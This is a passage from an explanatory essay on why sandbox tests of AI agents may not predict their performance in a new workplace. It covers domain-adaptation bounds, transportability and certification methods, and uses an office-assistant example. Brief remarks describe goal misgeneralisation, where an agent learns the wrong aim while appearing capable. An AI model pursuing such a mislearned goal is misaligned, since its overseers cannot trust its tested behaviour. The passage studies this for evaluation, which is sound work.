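The first two steps are premises and the others follow from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, states a version of the argument for targets that contain inputs absent from the source. In that case, source data alone cannot give a guarantee about the target without further assumptions. The argument doesn't imply that the agent will fail, or that source tests are useless. If an agent can't book a meeting in the sandbox, an evaluator can reject it for a job booking meetings without knowing much about the branch.

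Two agents can also score the same in the source environment and differ only in the target environment, like the two that DeepMind trained to reach a reward in a square room. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents that operate computers while the contents change. It checks some of its tests by admitting a changed task only if a reference program solves both the original and the changed version, and a deliberately deficient program solves only the original. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur whenever training doesn't distinguish between two goals.

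### A bound on the target error

Learning theorists have worked out the mathematics for a simpler case, a classifier that gives each input one of two labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d̂ + 4√[(2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The terms are:

- **εₜ(h)** is the error rate of the classifier h in the target, which the evaluator wants to know.
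- **εₛ(h)** is its error rate in the source, which ordinary tests measure.
- **d̂** is the estimated divergence between the inputs in the two environments. Take any two classifiers of the same type as h and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. Testers can estimate it without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
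- **The square root** allows for chance in that estimate. It shrinks as m′, the number of inputs sampled from each environment, grows. It is larger for more flexible types of classifier, which have a higher v (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension).
- **λ** is the joint error. For each classifier of the same type as h, add its source error to its target error. The lowest total is λ.

If the joint error is small, at least one classifier works well in both environments. But the joint error is difficult to establish because it includes an error rate in the target environment. Calculating that rate requires correct answers for target inputs, which no amount of source data can supply.

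Suppose the source environment contains invoices for odd amounts from €1 to €199, and the correct decision is to reject them all. The target environment contains invoices for even amounts from €2 to €200, and the correct decision is to approve them all. The classifier can only approve every invoice below some cutoff and reject the rest. If it rejects everything, it makes no errors in the source and is wrong about every invoice in the target.

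The inputs show almost no sign of this. Any range of amounts contains nearly the same share of the source invoices as of the target invoices, so half the divergence is only 1%. But the joint error is 100%, because the source and target errors of every cutoff add up to at least 100%.

The bound is useful for identifying what the target error depends on, but rarely for calculating an actual failure rate. For a fairly simple type of classifier (v = 10) and 10,000 inputs from each environment, the square-root term alone is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence.

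### Two targets that look the same

The invoice example adapts one from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They consider a learner that has source inputs with the correct answers and target inputs without them. They prove that neither a small divergence nor a small joint error guarantees success if the other may be large.

Many researchers also assume covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer for any given input is the same in both environments. This assumption doesn't prevent the learner from failing in either case. The invoices satisfy it trivially, because no amount occurs in both environments.

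The proofs construct two targets with the same inputs but opposite correct answers, both consistent with everything in the source. The learner receives the same data in either case, so it can't tell which target it faces, even if it collects more data of the same kind. Whatever classifier it chooses, the error rates in the two targets add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

An evaluator has an easier job than a learner because the classifier already exists and only its accuracy is unknown. But *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this advantage doesn't help in general. Even with perfect knowledge of the source and of the target's inputs, an evaluator can find an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines the correct answers in the target.

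Suppose the office assistant treats every urgent-sounding message as fraud and every other message as genuine. In 1,000 sandbox messages, it makes 100 errors, or 10%:

| | Fraud | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds urgent | 90 | 90 |
| Doesn't sound urgent | 10 | 810 |

At the live office, half of all messages sound urgent, but nobody has checked which ones are fraud. Fraud may have become more common, while fraudsters and honest senders write as they did before. In that case, half of the messages are fraud, and the assistant's error rate is still 10%. Or urgent messages, both genuine and fraudulent, may have become more common, and an urgent message is still equally likely to be either. The error rate is then about 26%.

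No method can give the right answer under both explanations. To find out which explanation is correct, someone has to check some live messages or learn why more of them sound urgent. Garg and colleagues' method of estimating accuracy works well on many real shifts, but they stress that every such method depends on assumptions about the shift, stated or not.

### Why trial and error is not a safe way to find out

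The company could test the assistant in the live office. This is reasonable if someone can undo every mistake, but some actions are irreversible.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent can take action A or action B. In one environment, A earns a point at every step, while B leads to a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing. In a second environment, the effects of A and B are swapped.

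Over 1,000 steps, choosing correctly is worth about 1,000 points. If the agent chooses A first with probability p, it loses an average of 1,000(1 − p) points where B is the trap and 1,000p where A is the trap. These losses add up to 1,000, so whatever p is, the agent loses at least 500 points on average in one of the environments. After one step it knows which environment it is in, but by then it may be trapped. An assistant faces a similar problem if it has to press "submit" to learn whether an order goes to a reviewer or straight to the supplier. Kosoy concludes that the problem cannot be solved without prior knowledge of the environment, which developers can build into the agent or an adviser can supply.

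In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They proved that if no course of action secures nearly maximal reward forever, every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. This is consistent with the guarantee, because an agent that makes the best of a trap counts as acting optimally. The theorem covers only agents that explore this thoroughly, and few deployed agents do.

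Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. Another common approach is to reset the environment after each attempt. A good sandbox allows both recovery and resets, but a live office may not, which is one reason that an agent's sandbox scores can be a misleading guide to how it will perform in the office.

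An agent can sometimes learn about irreversible outcomes from records of other attempts. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) describes an agent that can reach its goal in 10 units of time across thin ice or in 20 by a detour. On the ice, it has a 50% chance of falling through and losing the whole episode of 50 units, so the direct route takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units. A model that predicts only the average outcome of each action predicts a state somewhere between crossing and falling through, so a planner that relies on it doesn't account for the danger.

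Chowdhury and colleagues trained their planner on recorded runs. None of the runs included a recovery from a fall, so the planner learned that falls were permanent without anyone labelling them. The planner had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on nine simulated tasks. But the records already contained information about the target environment, including failures there, and the researchers used the simulator's position log to find the moments just before a random outcome.

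A live trial long enough to support a strict claim can cause the harm the claim is meant to rule out. If the assistant's true rate of serious errors were one in 4,000, the required trial of 12,000 tasks would produce an average of three such errors, involving real suppliers and real money.

### Does broad training make most targets familiar?

Theorems about classifiers with one source may seem out of date. Large models have trained on so much text, code and imagery that few workplaces are entirely new to them. There is also a theoretical case for optimism. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Richens and Everitt have shown that an agent that is robustly capable in an environment must have learned how that environment works, including its causes and effects. (It may still have learned the wrong aim.)

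Broad training helps, as it probably did for the robot model π0.5, but there is good evidence that it doesn't remove the problem. In *OODBench* (2026), out-of-distribution images lowered the performance of nine large vision-language models, and the drop was more even across the models than the drop from images that were merely hard.

More varied training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two vision-language models to resist misleading cues in images. As the training included more kinds of cue, the models got better at resisting kinds they hadn't seen, but worse on ordinary images. Both were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the trade-off may be weaker in current models.

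General training data is also unlikely to include some facts about a workplace, such as which of two similarly named suppliers has this year's contract. Familiarity isn't enough by itself either, since the assistant in the ten-step example had met the special step in the sandbox and still failed at it 30% of the time. Broad training reduces the number of environments in which an agent would fail, but an evaluator still has to find out whether the target environment is one of those that remain.

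### When source and target accuracy rise together

A more serious objection comes from experiments. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models and found that those with higher accuracy in the source usually had higher accuracy in the target too. On a suitably stretched scale, the results often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains:

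| Target | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the CIFAR-10 image set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| A new version of the ImageNet image set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The theoretical bounds allow target accuracy to vary widely, but in these cases a model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy well.

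High accuracy in one environment does not always predict high accuracy in another. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for cancer in tissue images, using images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in the training data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

A model's accuracy in the source environment can also correlate positively with its accuracy in the target environment overall, but negatively for some groups within the target. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to recognise abnormal chest X-rays. Across all the images from the target hospital system, source and target accuracy correlated at 0.86. But in a subset containing 77%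 of those images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better in the source tended to do worse. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were among those for whom models with higher source accuracy did worse.

The result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers searched for the subset with the most negative correlation they could find. But they checked it on models not used in the search, and random subsets still showed the positive correlation. The size of the effect also varies. In a set of drawings and photographs, such a subset made up only 6% of the target.

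When higher scores in the source environment go with lower scores in the target, the likely cause is a spurious correlation, a cue that works in the source but not in the target. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and concludes that any animal on grass is a cow. A model that is better at using grass as a cue does better in the source and worse on a camel in a meadow. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the usual relationship, in which models that score higher in the source also score higher in the target.

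The regular lines may therefore partly reflect which targets researchers chose. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* identifies the conditions under which a shift will expose a model's reliance on such cues, and shows that the line disappears under them. Most of the leading test sets it audited still had the line, which suggests they lack the kind of shift they were meant to test. Methods that predict target accuracy from unlabelled data also perform poorly under this kind of shift, according to *ODP-Bench* (2025).

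Even when models' scores in two environments fall on a perfectly straight line, an evaluator still needs test results from the target environment. Scores in the two environments aren't equal, so someone has to test other models in the target environment, with correct answers to grade them against, to find the line. This relationship is most useful when a company wants to replace a model in an environment where it has already tested many others.

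Even a correct forecast of an agent's accuracy would not show how much supervision it needs. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu compared two systems that were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on the same work. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. Across 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system's confidence indicated which cases needed review.

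### Are the worst cases too contrived?

The impossibility theorems need only one contrived target to exist, such as a rule that approves invoices for even amounts and rejects those for odd ones. They don't show that such a target is likely, and no real clerk follows that rule. In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues write that adaptation to new domains clearly works in practice. A proof in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that general agents are not universal also relies on a contrived case, a goal constructed to make the agent fail.

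Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. It also describes settings in which having target inputs without their correct answers provably helps the learner.

The objection is right that a company cannot use these theorems to judge how worried to be. But the four-step argument needs only two plausible targets that differ in something important, such as a head office that rarely buys from similarly named firms and a branch that often does.

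An evaluator can also assign probabilities to the possible targets instead of preparing for the worst. Suppose the company has already put the assistant in 20 offices, where 19 had a task mix like the sandbox's and one had a mix like the branch's. For another office chosen in the same way, the expected failure rate is 0.95 × 1.6% + 0.05 × 18.8%, or about 2.5%. This estimate is sensible, but it comes from experience with those 20 offices, not from the sandbox.

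### Agents that learn on the job

An assistant that keeps notes and learns from corrections might fail at an unfamiliar step in its first week and master it by the second. Its score on the day of release would then be a poor predictor of its long-run performance.

How much this helps depends on how many errors the assistant makes while it learns, and how serious they are. If the branch handled 200 tasks a day, 120 would include the special step, and the assistant would choose the wrong supplier in about 36 of those. If it took five working days to learn the difference, it would make up to 180 such errors. That may be tolerable if a clerk corrects them all in draft, but not if the orders have already gone to the wrong firm. The assistant also needs prompt feedback to learn, and the company might not discover a wrong order until the invoice arrived a month later.

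An agent that learns also keeps changing after its tests, and it could pick up bad habits from busy reviewers who approve faulty orders.

A company can reasonably release the agent with little advance knowledge and let it learn if mistakes do little damage, are easy to reverse and are noticed quickly. But someone has to establish beforehand that this is true at that particular office, and sandbox tests are a poor way to do so because every mistake in the sandbox does little damage and can be reversed.

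## What must be known about the target for a guarantee to hold

An evaluator can judge how well an AI office assistant will do in a branch office without knowing everything about the office, and sometimes needs only a rough answer to one question.

In the ten-step example, the assistant's success rate is 0.990 − 0.296q, where q is the share of tasks that include a choice between two suppliers with nearly identical names. Suppose the branch manager doesn't know q but is sure it is between 10% and 30%. If the assistant handles this choice as well as it did in the sandbox, it will succeed on between 90.1% and 96.0% of tasks. A company that needs 90% can approve the assistant, and one that needs 97% can turn it down. One that needs 95% has to find out whether q is below about 13.5%.

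This range fails if the special step itself works differently at the branch. For example, the sandbox may show each supplier's town next to its name, while the branch's system shows only the name. The possible range depends on how much the evaluator can assume:

| What the evaluator knows | Possible success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% |
| q is 10% to 30%, and ordinary steps work as before | 69.3% to 99.0% |
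| The special step also works as before, with a success rate of 46% to 88% | 83.0% to 97.8% |
| The special step's success rate is exactly 70% | 90.1% to 96.0% |

(The third row uses the margin of error from the 20 sandbox tasks that contained the special step.)

### Which mechanisms may differ

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when a result from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. They had medical and social studies in mind, but the reasoning also applies to offices.

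They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A variable's mechanism is whatever determines its value from its causes. Wherever a variable's mechanism may differ between the two populations, they add a node, S, with an arrow to that variable. Leaving out the S node amounts to claiming that the mechanism is the same in both populations.

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group, and doctors want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. If the populations differ only in age, then

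P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over the age groups z

Here y is the outcome, and do(x) means that someone assigns the treatment x, as in a trial, instead of observing who chooses to take it. The star marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. If the treatment works for 80% of younger people and 40% of older people, it works for 70% of people in a city where three-quarters are younger, and for 60% in a city where half are.

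The ten-step calculation uses the same formula but replaces age with whether the special step is present. It is valid if an S node points to the mix of tasks and no S node points to the assistant's success on a given kind of task.

Data alone can't show which formula to use. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers record people's language skills but not their age. Skill varies with age, and age affects the outcome, but skill itself doesn't. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment if New Yorkers' skills differ only because they learn the language earlier, but it needs adjusting if their skills differ because they are older. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

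The office assistant could run into this problem if the purchasing system flags suppliers with similar names. Suppose it flags 2% of tasks in the sandbox and 60% at the branch. If the branch really has that many similar names, the assistant will succeed on 81.2% of tasks. But if the branch's software flags names more readily and the true share is still 2%, the sandbox figure of 98.4% holds. The S node points to the suppliers in the first case and to the flag in the second, so someone has to ask how the flag works.

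The formula changes again if the treatment affects z, as a drug might affect cholesterol. The weights must then come from people in New York who take the drug. Likewise, agents often change their own mix of tasks. If the assistant tends to split orders among more suppliers, it will encounter similar names more often, and a q measured before it was deployed will be too low.

*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives the rules in a simple form. A result carries over unchanged if the diagram has no S nodes, or if removing the arrows into the treatment leaves no open path from an S node to the outcome. If open paths remain but the measured variables block them all, the result carries over with reweighting. Measured variables cannot block the path from an S node that points directly at the outcome.

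Pearl and Bareinboim report that the full set of rules is complete for causal effects, so if the rules give no formula, none exists without further assumptions. If every variable has an S node, nothing carries over, so the researcher must use the target's data alone.

The theory doesn't determine where the S nodes belong. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that placing them takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least makes the assumptions public, so a clerk at the branch can object that the supplier screen is different there.

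### Bounds when there is no exact answer

The rules often fail to give an exact figure for the error in the target, but the diagram and the source data may still limit how large it can be. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) finds the highest error among all targets compatible with both. That error is an upper limit for the real target, provided the diagram is right.

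To search all these possibilities, they reduce each unknown mechanism to a list of possible responses. If one yes-or-no variable affects another, the second can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the first, or the opposite. The unknown is how often each response occurs. The source data restrict these frequencies, and variables without S nodes must have the same frequencies in the target as in the source. A computer then searches for the permitted frequencies that give the highest error. For larger problems, neural networks replace the list.

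In one example, a classifier must predict a yes-or-no answer. Ten inputs determine the answer, but hidden noise reverses it 20% of the time. In the sources, a clue called W almost always indicates whether the noise has reversed the answer. Another clue, Z, copies the correct answer 90% of the time and copies W the rest of the time. The diagram allows the ten inputs and W to behave differently in the target.

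| The classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in one possible target | Highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten inputs and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 90% |
| The ten inputs only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

Anyone choosing by source scores would pick the first classifier, which does best in both sources and worst in the target.

The last column is too optimistic because the example's equations allow worse targets than the search found. If W always shows the opposite of what it should, the first classifier is wrong every time. If the ten inputs are also all zero, W never matches the answer, and Z is wrong 10% of the time. The theorem guarantees a limit only if the search finds the true worst case, and a search that stops short makes a classifier look safer than it is.

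Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which they coloured so that the colour matched the correct label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The diagram allowed this match to change in the target. An ordinary classifier could then be wrong about 95% of the time. The classifier they trained against the worst permitted targets learned to ignore colour, and its error stayed at about 25%. They point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because only their method used the information that colour might be unreliable.

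*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits (2025)* extends the idea to the effects of actions, and counts a bound as informative only if it is narrower than 0 to 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making (2026)* combines several sources by taking the overlap of their bounds. If head-office data imply that the assistant will succeed on 85% to 97% of the branch's tasks, and data from a second branch imply 80% to 94%, the combined range is 85% to 94%. If no source narrows the range, it stays at 0% to 100%. Ranges that don't overlap are a warning that an assumption is wrong or that the samples were too small.

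All these methods require someone to draw the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that this restricts them to a fairly narrow class of problems, since the causes of individual pixels or words are hard to reason about. A purchasing process with a dozen known steps is a better candidate for these methods than an agent's whole inbox.

### What success in many settings proves

A diagram can be worth drawing even for an agent that already does well in many different settings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how that treatment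 affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices by gradually varying the environment and recording the points where the agent's best choice changes. These points reveal the probabilities of different outcomes, and enough of them reveal the whole causal diagram. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a shift.

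The theorem requires the agent to succeed under changes to every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of those changes. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This assumption suits a system that makes diagnoses but not an assistant whose orders change what is in stock, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment, but they vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Suppose that on every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, and

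|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, that the environment's rules stay the same, and that every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned anything about these probabilities.

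The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 50 sub-goals, the error bound is still about 0.006, six times P. An agent could therefore meet this standard while treating a one-in-1,000 accident as impossible.

An evaluator can't use either theorem to approve an agent for a new environment, because both assume the agent succeeds. If the evaluator already knew that the assistant did well under every relevant shift, they could approve it without a theorem. Success at many goals in the sandbox isn't enough for approval either. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

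Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much can remain uncertain even when everyone knows what will change. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far:

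| | Good outcomes with treatment A | Good outcomes with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The agent will choose B if it has learned model 1 and A if it has learned model 2. Only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces, so the data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level. The more common the new condition was in the original data, the better the chance of ruling out one of the choices. Bellot and colleagues conclude that evaluators may need to find out which model the agent has learned, since its behaviour in the source environment may not reveal this.

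### Certifying one step at a time

*World Models in Pieces*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looks for parts of an environment that an agent understands well enough to rely on. It first proves that no guarantee can cover every goal for an imperfect agent that always makes the same choice given the same goal and state. For any failure rate below 100%, there is some goal on which such an agent's failure rate is higher, measured against the best possible performance.

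The proof builds this goal by repeating one at which the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the agent's chance of success on a task is 99% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding 100 times in a row is at most 37% of the best possible (0.99¹⁰⁰), and more repetitions bring that figure toward zero. The proposition does not cover agents that remember a failed attempt and try something else.

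The paper therefore certifies single transitions, meaning that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose a search in the supplier database brings up the right record with probability P = 0.8. A tester gives the assistant a choice of two goals:

- run the search 49 times and get the right record exactly r times
- run the search 49 times and get the right record exactly r + 1 times

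The higher count is more likely if P is greater than (r + 1)/50. An assistant that has learned the correct probability will therefore choose the higher count when r is small and the lower count when r is large. The tester tries every r from 0 to 48 and notes the first r at which the assistant chooses the lower count. If that r is 40, the estimate of P is 40.5/50, or 0.81.

In general, with n repetitions and a shortfall of at most δ from the best possible, the error for a certified transition satisfies

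|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term arises because 49 repetitions can only place P within steps of 0.02. The second allows for imperfect choices. With n = 49, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.8, the bound is 0.011 + 0.009, or about 0.02. Each repetition involves two sub-goals, and the full goal has 99. For goals of that length, the bound from Richens and colleagues is about 0.06.

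This was tested in a simulated maze with 625 positions. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it often went round in circles. This suggests using limited testing time to certify the transitions that many tasks depend on and ignoring the rest, but that requires knowing which transitions those are in the target.

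A bigger difficulty for unfamiliar environments is that the paper's Algorithm 1 takes the true P as an input. It calculates the range of probabilities that the agent's choices imply, and issues a certificate only if the true value lies in that range. The certificate therefore confirms that the agent has learned a probability that the tester already knows. The researchers knew every probability in the maze because they had built it.

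The evaluator often doesn't know P in an unfamiliar target. Suppose the evaluator uses the sandbox value of 0.8, but the search works only half the time at the branch. The assistant can be certified and still be wrong by about 0.3. The paper suggests getting P from a simulator, logs or targeted measurements, and notes that the method doesn't cover a completely unknown environment without further assumptions.

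Logs are the most promising of these for an office, because staff have been using the same systems for years. Estimating a probability of 0.8 to within 0.02 takes about 1,500 recorded attempts. A busy office will have that many supplier searches on record, but probably not that many disputed invoices.

The method also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible steps. It could certify the supplier search, which many tasks depend on, but not sending an order. Algorithm 1 uses only the agent's first action, which shows which goal the agent has chosen but not whether it could achieve that goal.

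### When the advance knowledge is wrong

The methods need different kinds of information, and they fail in different ways if that information is wrong.

| Method | Needed in advance | What it gives | If that knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for the task mix | Limits on q, and grounds for thinking that each step works as before | A range of success rates | The true rate may lie outside the range |
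| Transportability | A causal diagram with every possible difference marked, and data from the target for any reweighting | One figure | The figure is wrong, and more source data won't correct it |
| Partial transportability | The same kind of diagram, and source data | A limit on the error | The true error may exceed the limit |
| World-model theorems | Evidence of success under many shifts or at many goals | Proof that the agent's choices encode an accurate model | The model may be wrong anywhere |
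| Structural certification | The true probability of each step in the target | A bound on the agent's error about that step | The certificate describes a different environment |

In the ten-step example, a small error in q does little damage, because each percentage point of error changes the success rate by only 0.3 points. If the manager says 30% and the true figure is 35%, the assistant's success rate is about 1.5 points below the lower limit. But if the supplier screen is different and the assistant always picks the wrong firm, its success rate at q = 30% is 69.3%, more than 20 points below that limit.

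Diagrams have a similar asymmetry. Leaving out a real difference may give a false guarantee, while marking a mechanism as possibly different when it is the same makes the range wider than necessary, so it is safer to add the S node when in doubt. But too many S nodes make the range too wide to use, and the company then has to collect data from the branch or keep the assistant away from the steps in question.

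A false assumption usually doesn't show up in the calculation. The evaluator with the wrong supplier screen gets the same range, 90.1% to 96.0%, as the evaluator with the right one. The joint error in the Ben-David bound is just as easy to miss. Someone therefore has to check the assumptions at the branch, by comparing the two screens and probing for hidden faults, before anyone relies on the range.

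## Gather information about the target before release

The estimate that the AI office assistant would succeed on 90.1% to 96.0% of the branch's tasks assumed that 10% to 30% of tasks involve suppliers with nearly identical names, and that each step works as it did in the sandbox. The company can check both assumptions before release, using sources of information that differ in cost, danger and what they can reveal.

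| Source | Cost | Danger | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests without correct answers | Low | Almost none | The mix of tasks, and signs that accuracy has dropped | Which answers are right |
| Recordings from the real setting, used with a simulator | Low once the recordings exist | Almost none | Which of several agents is likely to do best | What the agent's own actions would do |
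| Probes of the live system | Moderate | Some, because a probe is a real action | Hidden faults that someone thought to look for | Other faults |
| Rehearsal on past traffic | High, since it needs large logs and realistic tools | Low with simulated tools | How often known kinds of misbehaviour will occur | New uses and very rare events |

### Requests without correct answers

The branch has years of old messages and orders. They aren't labeled with what the assistant should have done, but they are enough to estimate q, the share of tasks with similarly named suppliers. If 180 of 1,000 past tasks involved such suppliers, q is about 18%, give or take 2.4 points, and the assistant should succeed on about 93.7% of tasks. A company that needs 95% could stop gathering information at this point, because the estimate is below its requirement.

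It is harder to find out from unlabelled data whether the assistant still handles each kind of task as well as before. Most methods rely on the model's confidence. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, turn this idea into a statistical test for classifiers, which could include the part of the assistant that sorts mail:

1. On labelled source data, they train a small model to predict whether each of the classifier's answers is right. It uses 12 signals, such as the highest probability the classifier gives to any label.
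2. They average these predictions over a separate set of source data and over the unlabelled target data. The averages are estimates of the classifier's accuracy in the two settings.
3. They test whether accuracy in the target is lower by more than a chosen margin. The result is "suitable" only if the data make such a drop implausible, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

Suppose the margin is 5 points and the estimated accuracy is 92% in the sandbox and 90% at the branch. If the predictions for individual messages have a standard deviation of 15 points, 1,000 messages from each place give a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 2-point drop is then more than four standard errors below the margin, so the result is "suitable". With 50 messages from each place, the standard error is 3 points, and the result for the same drop is inconclusive.

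Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. The test never approved a data set on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it approved over 80% of those on which accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. These results are good, but the experiments reused 46 sets of target images and three trained models, so they amount to far fewer than 29,000 independent trials.

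The test can control the rate of wrong approvals only if the predictions are about as accurate in the target as in the source, or if someone knows how far off they are. Suppose the method overestimates accuracy by 1 point in the sandbox and 6 points at the branch. To keep the true drop within 5 points, the margin has to shrink to 5 + 1 − 6 = 0. Measuring the 6-point error requires correct answers for some of the branch's messages. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample from time to time, although they didn't make this correction in their experiments.

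Garg and colleagues proved that no such method works in general without assumptions about the shift. Pouget and colleagues accept this and limit their claims to average accuracy, so their method is unsuitable for rare, serious errors.

The test could also go badly wrong with a poorly chosen signal. If confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the small model will predict roughly the source accuracy for every input. The estimates for the two places will then be nearly equal, and the test will tend to return "suitable" however accurate the answers are at the branch. This is a real danger for agents, since the confidence estimates of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Evaluators should therefore check how well the signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones in the source before using them on the target.

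Disagreement between models gives a cruder estimate that doesn't depend on confidence. If two versions of the assistant sort 20% of the branch's messages differently, at least one of them is wrong about each of those messages. Their error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one version has an error rate of 10% or more. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because two models that learned from the same sandbox may make the same mistakes.

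### Recordings and a few real trials

Robot developers often train many control programs, or policies, in simulation and then have to choose one for the real robot. In an early study of this problem, *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021), Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues trained 60 policies to lift a small cube with a robot arm. Testing one policy on the real arm took 60 to 75 minutes, so they looked for a way to rank the policies without these tests.

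They first scored each policy in simulation under varied lighting and textures. They then fed it recorded images from the real laboratory and measured how unusual its internal activity was compared with training. They reasoned that a policy with broad enough training should respond to the real laboratory as if it were another simulated room. They rescaled both scores to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, then multiplied them.

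The recordings came from a scripted controller, and the same recordings were used for every policy. As few as 64 images, one from the start of each recorded attempt, worked about as well as all 704. Leibovich and colleagues ran the policies on the real arm for about 130 hours to check the rankings. Across 225 combinations of settings, the combined score ranked the policies better than simulation alone in 87% of cases. The improvement averaged 53% when the simulated test had no variation in appearance but only 5% when it had a lot, so a simulation with highly varied appearance already provided most of the information.

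The score only ranks the policies against each other, so one of the 60 would come first even if none could lift the cube. In the real tests, success ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged about 30%, which nobody could have worked out from the ranking. Recorded images show what the target looks like but not how it responds. A heavier cube of the same size and colour would look identical, but the policy might drop it.

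A few real trials can correct a simulator's success rate. The evaluator runs some of the same tasks in both places and adds the average difference to the simulated rate:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

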